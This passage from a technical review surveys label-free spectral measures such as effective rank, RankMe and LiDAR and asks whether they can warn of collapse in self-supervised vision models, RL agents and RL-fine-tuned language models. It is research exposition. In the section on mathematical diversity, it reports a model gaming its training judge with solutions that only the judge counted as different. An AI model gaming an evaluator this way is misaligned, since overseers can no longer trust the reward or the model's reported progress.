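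On ImageNet, the models chosen by RankMe were on average less than half a percentage point less accurate than those chosen with labels. The decay exponent was less reliable. For VICReg's learning rate, it selected a model whose embeddings gave 36.2% accuracy, while RankMe and the labels both selected one with 59.7%. On the other datasets, the decay exponent did slightly better than RankMe on average when the probe used embeddings, but its worst choices lost more accuracy. Garrido and colleagues attribute its failures to embeddings whose spectra do not follow a power law, as happens under collapse.

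RankMe also failed to pick the best model in some cases. For one of DINO's temperature settings, it selected a model with 53.3% accuracy when 54.6% was available. With VICReg on a dataset of car models, the highest rank did not give the best accuracy. The mathematical argument for RankMe is that a linear probe cannot create directions missing from its input, so a low rank limits how well it can fit the labels. Once the rank exceeds the number of classes, this limit no longer matters, and the extra directions may not be useful. Garrido and colleagues therefore describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

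Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues argued in *α-ReQ* (2022) that the decay exponent should be close to 1. In their analysis of linear regression, a large exponent makes a readout slow to train because some directions have very little variance, while a small one weakens the guarantee on its error for new data. They measured the exponent at many layers of nine pretrained networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and vision transformers), and of a ResNet-50 trained with four different objectives. On a dataset of everyday objects, the exponent's correlation with accuracy was about 0.92 in magnitude.

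Part of that correlation may come from depth, because later layers were more accurate, as expected of networks trained to recognise objects, and also had exponents closer to 1. Comparing complete models is more relevant to monitoring. Agrawal and colleagues trained Barlow Twins with many combinations of learning rate, projector width and the strength of its penalty on correlated activations. The exponent tracked accuracy across these runs, whereas the training loss no longer separated good models from bad. Computing the exponent for ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a linear probe. Their selection procedure still used labels because it ran probes on the promising models to find the best range of exponents.

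Agrawal and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that shows a limit of every spectral statistic. Shuffling a good set of hidden states among the images, so that a photograph of a dog gets the vector that belonged to a car, leaves the spectrum unchanged because the set of vectors is the same. But a linear probe can no longer predict the right labels.

### LiDAR and useless variation

A high rank can also come from variation unrelated to the image's content. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out that a random network may have a high effective rank, and that multiplying the hidden states by a suitable matrix can give them almost any spectrum. Many training objectives also reward spread directly, which encourages the network to produce variation even if it carries no information.

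LiDAR compares two kinds of variance. For each image, it averages the embeddings of many views. The covariance of these averages, $\Sigma_b$, shows how images differ from one another, while $\Sigma_w$ shows how views of the same image differ. LiDAR is the effective rank of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

which divides the variance between images by the variance within them. For example, suppose embeddings have two directions, each with a total variance of 5. In the first, 4 comes from differences between images and 1 from differences between views. In the second, the figures are 0.1 and 4.9. Ordinary effective rank is 2, because the total variances are equal. The ratios are 4 and about 0.02, so LiDAR is about 1.03. Stretching either direction would multiply both its variances by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

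Thilak and colleagues compared the two statistics on five self-supervised methods. With VICReg, the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy across hyperparameter settings fell from 0.61 after 20 epochs to 0.32 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.92. With I-JEPA, a method that predicts hidden parts of an image, LiDAR also did better when they varied one hyperparameter at a time. When they varied all of them at random, computing RankMe on augmented views gave the highest correlation, 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for LiDAR. But selecting a model by RankMe gave 53.4% accuracy, while selecting by LiDAR gave 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders they measured. The best available model had 69.0% accuracy.

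Within a single I-JEPA run, effective rank rose early in training and then dropped quickly, and accuracy was highest far from the peak in rank. LiDAR started low and climbed steadily, following accuracy more closely. But LiDAR needs many views of each image (50 views of each of 1,000 images in the I-JEPA experiments), and it correlated negatively with accuracy for some high-dimensional VICReg embeddings.

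### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies tested these statistics on more models and on different kinds of failure. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 pretrained vision models on six datasets. Across all models, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. The correlation was much stronger within a single family of architectures, where it was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons.

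Much of this apparent support for RankMe may reflect the width of the models. A wider model has more activations per hidden state, so it can have a higher effective rank, and it may also be more accurate because it is larger. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by width, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. Width stays constant during a fine-tuning run, so this source of correlation would not help a monitor.

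The study also contradicts the claim that an exponent near 1 is best. If it were, accuracy should rise as exponents below 1 increase towards it, but on three datasets the relationship was significantly negative. The most reliable statistic was intrinsic dimension, which uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally. Lower values went with higher accuracy. This is compatible with a preference for high effective rank, because a curve has low intrinsic dimension but can wind through many directions. Whether fewer dimensions are a good sign therefore depends on how they are counted.

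A representation can also get worse for one purpose while it improves for another. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that performance on dense tasks, in which a model makes a prediction for each part of an image, declined during self-supervised training. The final checkpoint was significantly worse on these tasks than the best one, even though longer training generally improves classification of whole images. A spectral statistic that tracks image classification could therefore miss this decline.

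*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested directly whether such statistics detect a decline within a run. Kakati trained small encoders on artificial images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, which sets the overall brightness. Training used a simplified version of LeJEPA, a method that brings the embeddings of two views together while pushing embeddings towards a normal distribution. At each checkpoint, linear readouts were used to predict the three factors from the hidden states. Kakati defined failure by the readouts' average accuracy, measured as the share of variance explained in new images, so the definition did not depend on the spectrum.

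In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, this readability rose and then fell abruptly. The training loss kept falling and effective rank rose, so both appeared to show progress. Subtracting the mean did not remove the problem, as centred effective rank still rose in 11 of 13 declining runs examined more closely. The encoders had lost one combination of the three factors and kept the others, while the variance became more evenly spread.

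Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals and applied three standard methods for detecting sudden changes, with thresholds set on separate runs. Even the best combinations, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest effective rank did no better than taking the last one, and both choices lost a median of 0.21 in readability compared with the best checkpoint. The decay exponent was an exception in that it was worse in the declining runs, but selecting by it also favoured early checkpoints in healthy runs.

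LiDAR rarely caught the decline when Kakati computed it from the training views. A version that mistakenly grouped images with the same energy but different shapes did much better, flagging most declines on time with few false alarms. Building these groups requires knowing which factors generated the images, which is impossible with ordinary photographs. Even then, the statistic rose during the decline, so anyone reading it as a quality score would have thought the encoder was improving.

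These results come from small encoders and one image generator. A model trained with a different objective, reconstructing hidden parts of images, did not decline. The results show that a rising effective rank cannot rule out such losses, but not how often they occur in large models.

### What carries over to RL fine-tuning

In dimensional collapse, the hidden states stop varying along some directions. A fall in effective rank measures this directly, but not how much it reduces accuracy. Mode collapse and reward hacking are properties of a model's behaviour rather than its representation, so connecting them to the spectrum requires separate evidence.

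The shuffling argument applies to language models too. If training swapped the final hidden states of two prompts, the model would begin answering each prompt as if it had been given the other, but the spectrum would be unchanged. Rank also limits the linear readout in a language model, because the last layer computes token scores linearly from the hidden state. But a model can have more than enough directions and still choose the same answer every time, and it can lose directions that its answers never depended on.

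LiDAR's distinction between useful and useless variation has a counterpart in language models, where hidden states can vary between prompts or between several answers to the same prompt. Vision researchers wanted a statistic that didn't require labelled images. That reason is weaker in RL fine-tuning, because a run already produces answers and rewards at every step, which a team can check directly.

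In a 2025 study of language models, Li and colleagues found that RLVR narrowed the spectrum and reduced the variety of answers. This finding alone does not show which change came first.

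## Rank loss in agents trained by RL from scratch

Before RL became a routine stage of language model training, researchers mostly used it to train randomly initialised networks to play video games or control simulated robots. These networks are small enough to train hundreds of times, so experiments on rank and failure can go further than they have in language models. Researchers have looked for the cause of rank loss, tried to prevent it, and tested whether it predicts failure on held-out runs.

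An RL agent observes a state, such as a game screen, chooses an action and receives a reward. The total reward over an episode is called the return, and it is the usual measure of performance. In these studies, rank is a property of the agent's features, which are the hidden states of its last hidden layer, collected over many game states.

### Value networks that learn from their own estimates

Many agents train a value network, or critic, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. In Q-learning, each update moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ towards the target

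$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ the next state, $Q_{\text{old}}$ an earlier copy of the network and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the old network's estimate for the best next action is 10, the target is 10.9. Most of the target comes from the network's earlier output, so researchers call the method bootstrapping.

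*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2020) found that the feature rank of networks trained by RL from scratch falls steeply after an initial learning period, and returns usually fall with it. In offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play, networks trained on Atari games ended up using only 20 to 100 of their 512 feature directions. A dataset four times larger did not prevent the decline. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step of play made rank fall faster and returns worse.

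Kumar and colleagues define effective rank as the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all singular values. This count is much more sensitive to weak directions than the entropy-based statistic of the same name. If one singular value is 100 and the other 511 are 1, the count is 506, whereas the entropy-based effective rank computed from the eigenvalues is about 1.6.

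They attribute the decline to the combination of gradient descent and bootstrapping. Gradient descent in deep networks strengthens strong directions faster than weak ones, as in the vision models that Jing and colleagues studied. In supervised learning the targets are fixed, so the weak directions remain in the data and the network can still learn them. With bootstrapping, the network's next targets come partly from its own output, in which the weak directions have already faded, so each round of training can weaken them further.

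One of their two mathematical models treats each round as reproducing only a fraction $a$ of the target along each direction, with $a$ closer to 1 for directions that are easy to learn. Suppose that the state never changes, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $a$ is 0.99 for one direction and 0.9 for another. After $k$ rounds, the reward's effect along a direction has built up in proportion to

$$1+\gamma a+(\gamma a)^2+\dots+(\gamma a)^{k-1}$$

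The two directions are equally strong after one round. After ten rounds the weaker one is 69% as strong as the other, and it eventually falls to 18%.

Experiments supported the idea that bootstrapping contributes to rank loss. When Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict the returns that actually followed each action, instead of bootstrapped targets, its rank did not collapse. With bootstrapped targets, rank still declined when they restarted the network from random weights before each round, so poor initial weights or damage carried over from earlier rounds could not fully explain the decline.

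They also tried to raise rank directly by adding a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. With a small offline dataset, the penalty improved DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data, on 11 games. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median performance of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The researchers describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

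Returns generally worsened as rank dropped, and then both collapsed together. The study therefore links rank to failure but does not show that rank can serve as an early warning.

### Agents with low rank and high returns

The link weakened when researchers varied more of the training setup. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) applied the same 99% count to agents trained offline. Among runs of a single algorithm with a small batch size and a few learning rates, higher rank was correlated with higher returns on Atari. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank matched the best returns in the narrow comparison, while others with a high rank played badly.

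Much of the original correlation depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. The ReLU function outputs zero for any negative input. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every state is called dead. It passes no gradient back and usually stops learning. If 500 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 12. Across 256 configurations on two Atari games, Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between rank and returns in ReLU networks, but not in networks that used tanh, a smooth function without a flat region at zero. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average, without a matching improvement in play.

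Their training curves also show that a falling rank is a poor alarm by itself, because a monitor that reacted to any large drop would stop a healthy run almost immediately. Offline DQN agents with ReLU units went through up to three phases. First, rank collapsed within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learned simple behaviour. It then rose as the agent learned to play well. If training continued long enough, rank often collapsed again, many units died and returns fell.

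Agents can also fail without losing rank. Gulcehre and colleagues trained an agent normally for 50 million frames, froze it, and trained a copy on the data the frozen agent continued to generate. The copy's rank stayed flat, but its returns collapsed. With two other learning rules, rank rose while returns fell. A penalty that spread out the features of different screens prevented rank collapse when its weight was large, but also made agents play worse.

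Rank loss can also occur without bootstrapping. Agents that imitated the recorded actions, with no value network, lost rank when the learning rate was high enough. At normal settings, their rank was much higher than DQN's, but they earned lower returns.

Gulcehre and colleagues then used rank to choose among 12 learning rates without playing the game. They scored each choice by its regret, a normalised measure of how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one. After 2 million updates, choosing the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, choosing by dead units did better, with a regret of 0.25 compared with 0.40 for rank, because rank had collapsed for most learning rates. A team would therefore need to know how far training had progressed to decide which measure to trust.

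### PPO policies with dead units

PPO is closer to language model training because it trains a policy directly and clips the updates. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied the features of PPO's policy network on six Atari games and four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained each robot with a tanh network and with a ReLU network, which made eight robot setups, and ran every configuration with five random seeds. To strain the features more, they increased the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of experience.

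They measured rank as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. Rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot setups. Returns collapsed in three of the games and on three of the four robots, so in at least two games rank fell without a collapse in returns.

The features' pre-activations, the values that units compute before applying the activation function, grew throughout training. Rank eventually declined, and in some runs it then collapsed at the same time as returns. More passes over each batch sped up both the growth and the decline. The growth came first, but it occurred in every game and robot setup, including those that did not collapse, so it would be an unreliable alarm on its own. Moalla and colleagues did not fit an alarm threshold or measure its lead time.

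In the Atari game examined most closely, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed, so the critic did not drive the collapse, at least in that game. In most environments, the critic's rank fell substantially only after the policy's returns had declined and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, where the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's.

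The collapsed policies had high entropy, unlike a language model in entropy collapse. Once nearly all the feature units had died, the output no longer depended on the game screen, only on a constant term in the last layer. The policy therefore chose among actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. A monitor that checked only for falling entropy would have missed the failure.

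Moalla and colleagues computed rank on states from the agent's own play. As with text that a model writes itself, rank could therefore fall because the agent visits fewer kinds of state, even if its network is unchanged. But dead units are damage within the network, and a separate test confirmed the damage. The researchers trained checkpoints for a fixed number of updates to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network on fixed data. Later checkpoints were left with larger errors, and the error rose sharply around the time of rank collapse. This loss of the ability to learn new targets, known as plasticity loss, explains why the collapsed policies did not recover.

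### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent sudden changes of this kind, but it only limits how far a state's own updates can push the policy in that state. An update for one state has little effect on another state with very different features, but if the two states' features point in the same direction, every update for one also changes the policy in the other.

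Moalla and colleagues demonstrate this with a policy that has two actions and only one working feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, both actions start with a probability of 0.5 in both states, and the updates favour the first action. With a clipping limit of 10%, state $x$ contributes to the updates until the first action's probability there reaches 0.55. The same change in the last layer has three times the effect on the scores in state $y$, where the probability rises to about 0.65. This 29% increase is almost three times the limit, even though $y$ stopped contributing to the updates when its increase reached 10%.

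The experiments showed the same pattern. While the features were rich, the size of the violations had no clear relationship with rank. Around collapse, some action probabilities fell far below the clipping limit. A poor representation therefore makes clipping less effective at restraining the policy, and the resulting updates can damage the representation further.

To break this cycle, Moalla and colleagues proposed Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalises changes in the features between the policy in training and the one that collected the current batch:

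$$L_{\text{PFO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \|\phi_\theta(s_t)-\phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the pre-activations in state $s_t$. The penalty uses pre-activations because dead units pass no gradient back from their outputs. PFO reduced the size of the pre-activations, the number of dead units and violations of the clipping limit, and it raised rank. PFO also prevented the collapse in returns on Phoenix and NameThisGame, two games where ordinary PPO often collapsed.

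PFO changed all of these at once, so its success does not show that rank was the one that mattered. Another intervention suggests that it was not. Letting the policy and the critic share all but their output layers lowered the highest ranks on the same two games, yet it helped to prevent collapse and sometimes improved returns. A moderately low rank could therefore be harmless, but on Gravitar, sharing caused the rank to collapse completely and ruined performance.

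### Forcing the features to spread out

A stronger intervention gives the features a particular distribution throughout training. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* that features should follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, because an agent's targets keep changing as it learns.

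They model the last layer as a set of weights $w$ that follows a moving ideal value $w^*$. If the features have covariance $\Sigma$ and the relationship between features and targets changes at the rate $\dot b$, the gap $e = w-w^*$ changes at the rate

$$\dot e = -2\Sigma e-\Sigma^{-1}\dot b$$

The first term closes the gap and the second reopens it. Along a direction with little variance, the gap closes slowly and each change in the targets has a large effect. If the targets change steadily, the gap settles at a size proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. For example, if two directions have a total variance of 2 and one has only 0.1, its gap is 100 times as large as it would be with an equal split. The model assumes a linear last layer and a constant covariance, which are only approximately true of real agents.

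Saheb Pasand and colleagues used SIGReg, a penalty that projects the features onto random directions and pushes each projection towards a normal distribution. On the full set of 57 Atari games, it improved PQN, a recent Q-learning method, on 51, with a median gain of 138% in the area under the learning curve. Rank stayed high, and fewer units became dormant (inactive or nearly so). PPO also improved on most games, but by less, and training on simulated robots became more stable.

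These results are good evidence that the distribution of the features affects learning, but they do not isolate the effect of rank. A simpler penalty that encouraged equal variance without a normal distribution did not achieve the same gains, and neither did penalties that spread features evenly but allowed more extreme values. SIGReg comes from LeJEPA, the vision method that Kakati used in simplified form. In those experiments, effective rank rose while the encoders lost information. A high rank under such a penalty is partly a result of the penalty, so a team that trains with it could not use rank as an independent health check.

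### A test of early warning on 612 runs

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested whether rank predicts that a run will later fail. Most of their 612 runs used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside critics that learn from bootstrapped targets. The rest used a related algorithm, TD3. The runs covered five simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid) and four update ratios (2, 4, 8 or 16 network updates per simulator step). Bu and colleagues used unusually wide critics, with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation layers, to make failures common enough to study. A set of 24 runs with standard networks of 256 units and smaller batches had no failures, even at the highest update ratio.

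Software stopped a run and counted it as failed if the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$, its average value estimate exceeded $10^6$ in magnitude, or either became non-finite. This definition does not involve rank, but it favours the value estimate as a predictor, because runaway estimates are one of the criteria. It also does not measure the agent's behaviour. Of 64 Walker2d runs, 31 failed, but only one of the 64 ended with a return below half its own best.

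For the forecasts, Bu and colleagues used the two setups in which some SAC runs failed within 80,000 steps and others did not, both with an update ratio of 4. On Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs failed, and on Ant, 11 of 32 did. They measured each signal by step 15,000, and the first failure came at about step 33,000. They scored each run with a simple classifier fitted to all the other runs from the same setup. Growth is the slope of the logarithm of the average value estimate between steps 5,000 and 15,000. The rank drop is the fall in effective rank, here the entropy-based version, from its peak after learning began.

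| Signal at step 15,000 | AUC on Walker2d (95% interval) | AUC on Ant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimate | 0.780 (0.655–0.885) | 0.978 (0.926–1.000) |
| Rank drop after learning starts | 0.792 (0.667–0.900) | 0.935 (0.831–1.000) |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 (0.250–0.522) | 0.372 (0.186–0.597) |

The rank drop predicted failure about as well as value growth did, and the Walker2d failures came 18,100 to 65,000 steps after the measurement. Within one training setup, then, rank loss can identify runs that are likely to fail well before they do.

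Dormant units gave no useful warning. Their AUCs fall below 0.5 because the test scores each run with a classifier trained on the other runs. Leaving out a failing run lowers the share of failures in the training data, so a classifier using an uninformative signal predicts a slightly lower risk for that run. Without a fitted classifier, the AUCs were 0.530 and 0.431, in line with guessing.

The Walker2d forecasts were less accurate on new data. Bu and colleagues chose the measurement window for value growth using their first 32 runs. The raw growth rate had an AUC of 0.875 on those runs and 0.723 on the next 32. With TD3, the forecast could not be distinguished from chance.

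They also compared the alarms by how much computation each would save. Stopping a run that would have failed counted as saving the steps left before its failure, and stopping a healthy run counted as losing the full 80,000. With thresholds set on other runs, the value-growth alarm caught 22 of the 31 Walker2d failures and stopped 6 of the 33 healthy runs, for a net saving of 444,000 steps. The rank-drop alarm caught 20 failures and stopped 5 healthy runs, for a net saving of 438,000 steps. On Ant, the value-growth alarm saved 247,000 steps and the rank-drop alarm saved 151,000. The dormant-unit alarm lost more steps than it saved in both environments.

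Calibrating even the better alarm used 64 Walker2d runs, which took 4.5 million steps. The researchers estimate that it would take 584 further runs of the same setup for the alarm to save that many steps. The thresholds also did not transfer between robots. The value-growth threshold from Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs.

The size of a dangerous rank drop also depended on the robot. By step 30,000, Ant critics at an update ratio of 4 had lost a median of 90% of the highest rank they reached after learning began, yet no run had failed. On Walker2d at a ratio of 16, the median loss by the same step was 43%, and all ten runs had failed.

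### Collapsed critics that kept learning

A large drop in a critic's rank can be harmless. Bu and colleagues called a setup collapsed if, in the median run, final rank was below 60% of its peak and more than half the units were dormant. HalfCheetah met this definition at all four update ratios, with about three quarters of the critic's units dormant, but none of its runs failed. At a ratio of 16, returns were still rising at step 60,000.

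Most of that drop occurred as soon as learning began. In one group of runs, the median effective rank was 415 in the untrained critic and 120 at the first measurement after learning started. The later decline, through step 30,000, was only 5 to 10%. The HalfCheetah runs therefore show that the initial drop is a poor warning sign, as Gulcehre and colleagues found with DQN, but they provide little evidence about the later drop that predicted failures on Walker2d and Ant. Although the HalfCheetah runs were healthy at first, one of the four continued to 200,000 steps ended with a return below half its best. Its value estimates had grown far larger than those of the other three but had not reached the failure threshold.

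Bu and colleagues logged 24 failing runs every 500 steps to find out whether rank or the value estimate changes first. For each signal, they took a baseline from the first 2,500 of the last 10,000 steps before failure, then looked for the first departure of at least three standard deviations. The value estimate departed in all 24 runs, a median of 6,310 steps before failure. The method could not detect departures more than 7,500 steps before failure, because the baseline covered the earlier steps.

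Rank departed from its baseline in only 14 of the runs, a median of 500 steps after the value estimate did. That delay equals a single logging interval and is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.453). When rank moves at all, the two signals appear to move at about the same time. These runs used update ratios of 8 and 16, so the result does not show which signal moves first in the slower failures that Bu and colleagues forecast at a ratio of 4.

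### Good forecasts that add little information

A signal can predict failure well on its own and still add nothing to another signal. If rank tends to fall when value estimates grow quickly, both measures will separate failing runs from healthy ones, but rank may add almost nothing once the growth rate is known.

On Ant this is close to what happened, as the rank correlation between value growth and the rank drop was 0.95. On Walker2d it was 0.59, so rank could add more information there. Bu and colleagues do not report whether adding rank to value growth improves the forecasts. They tested a model with 14 features, including measures of rank, dormant units, return, gradients and the raw value estimate. Its AUC was 0.736 on Walker2d and 0.952 on Ant, both lower than for value growth alone. But this does not rule out that rank helps, because the larger model did not include the slope of the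 logarithm, the best form of the value signal, and with so few runs the extra features may have caused overfitting.

SAC already computes the value estimate at every critic update, while measuring rank takes extra computation. Since the two are similarly accurate, there is little reason to measure rank as well.

Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, to the Walker2d critics did not separate the two signals either. It reduced value growth, the later loss of rank and dormancy together. None of the 32 normalised runs failed, compared with 17 of 32 ordinary runs from the same seeds. The normalised agents also learned less. Among pairs in which neither run failed, their median return was about a third of the ordinary agents'.

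### Differences from language model fine-tuning

GRPO has no value network, so the mechanism that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which a bootstrapped critic loses rank, does not apply. The best alarm from the 612 runs is also unavailable because it requires a value estimate. PPO fine-tuning trains a critic, but a warning from the critic may not describe the policy. In most of the environments that Moalla and colleagues studied, the critic lost rank only after the policy's returns had fallen.

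The steep early drop in rank occurs when a randomly initialised network begins to learn, whereas a language model starts RL with features it learned in pretraining. Normalisation layers prevented the Walker2d failures, and language models normally include them, but the policies that Moalla and colleagues trained did not. The timescales also differ. By step 15,000, an agent with an update ratio of 4 had made about 40,000 updates, while Verma's coding run collapsed within 30 training steps.

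The argument about clipping is the most likely to apply to language models, because it concerns the policy and GRPO uses the same clipping rule. If the hidden states for different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, an update for one prompt could push the token probabilities for another past the clipping limit. Moalla and colleagues tested only small networks without attention layers, so it is still unclear whether this happens in a language model.

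## Effective rank and the loss of varied answers in RLHF and RLVR models

Language models often give less varied answers after RL fine-tuning. Researchers first documented this loss by comparing sampled answers, without examining hidden states. Li and colleagues later tracked one model's spectrum through every stage of fine-tuning and found that effective rank fell during RLVR. The measure of variety and the text used to produce the hidden states both affect how much one can infer from this fall about the model's answers.

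### Variety before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a model before and after RL. They first trained LLaMA 7B on example summaries of Reddit posts. They then used PPO to maximise the score from a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

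To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over all posts. Across-input diversity takes one summary from each post and measures the variety of that set. A model that gave every post its own fixed summary would have no per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity could still be high.

Kirk and colleagues scored each set of summaries in three ways. The first is a count of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. The second is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings. The third is based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, as judged by another model.

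On the first two scores, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were also less varied, but by a much smaller margin. The third score showed no meaningful difference in either case. Smaller experiments with OPT, another family of models, gave similar results at several model sizes. Although the RLHF model's summaries were less varied, GPT-4 rated them higher in quality than the supervised model's on both Reddit posts and news articles.

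Something about the RL training itself, and not only the reward model's preferences, seems to contribute to the loss of diversity across posts. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the supervised model for each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The across-input diversity of the selected summaries was at least as high as the supervised model's on the first two scores.

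The evidence is weaker outside summarisation. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their scores, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on the longer answers that RLHF models tend to write. A stronger KL penalty should hold the model closer to the more varied supervised model, but it reduced both quality and per-input diversity.

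### Different words for the same approach

A model can vary its wording while solving every problem in the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or viewed it from a different perspective, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. The language model GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels in 85% of cases, so Lee and colleagues used it to sort larger numbers of solutions.

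Standard diversity metrics, including word-pair overlap and cosine distance between embeddings, often rated two solutions with the same approach as more different than two with different approaches. Small changes in wording or notation were enough to cause this. Correct solutions to one problem share much of their text whatever the approach, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way.

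Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They compared ordinary GRPO with methods that also reward variety, including two versions of a method called DIVER, one rewarding varied text and the other varied equations. For each model they estimated how many distinct approaches appear among 16 correct solutions to a problem. The results for the smaller model were:

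| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| DIVER, varied text | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, varied equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |

Every form of training reduced the number of approaches. DIVER kept its own measures of variety high during training, but about 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from more variation among solutions that used the same approach. Pass@32 rose in all three trained models, so an improvement in pass@k does not rule out a loss of variety. However, the accuracy figures come from a harder benchmark, while the approach counts come from problems that even the untrained model often solved.

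Directly rewarding varied approaches reduced variety more than ordinary GRPO did. With a smaller language model as the judge during training, the number of approaches fell to between 1.43 and 1.50 according to GPT-5.2, compared with 1.79 for ordinary GRPO. In one of these runs, the drop was only 18% according to the training judge but 38% according to GPT-5.2. The model had learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different. A spectral measure of variety could fail in the same way if a team used it as a reward.

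### Default answers that settle on one side

Variety also matters where reasonable people disagree. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side. They applied supervised fine-tuning to three models, DPO to one of them and RLHF to another, and tested checkpoints throughout training.

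With all three methods, the models increasingly favored the trained side when the prompt asked for neither. Under supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. In most of these failures, they could no longer tell which of the two actions matched the requested view.

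Much of this second loss was easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 checkpoints that almost never followed the opposing view and trained them briefly to match actions to views. Success at both recognising and following the views rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default answer changed little. Some of the recovery may have come from similar wording in the two kinds of prompt, but its speed suggests that the models had kept much of what they needed to tell the two sides apart. If so, their hidden states may have remained varied after their default answers collapsed, and a spectrum of those states would not have shown the collapse.

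### Why the best policy can be a narrow one

The standard training objective can favour a narrow set of answers even when the algorithm works perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to the RLHF objective. For one prompt, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives answer $y$ the probability

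$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why it is the solution:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative. The total is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and the divergence is zero.

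Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

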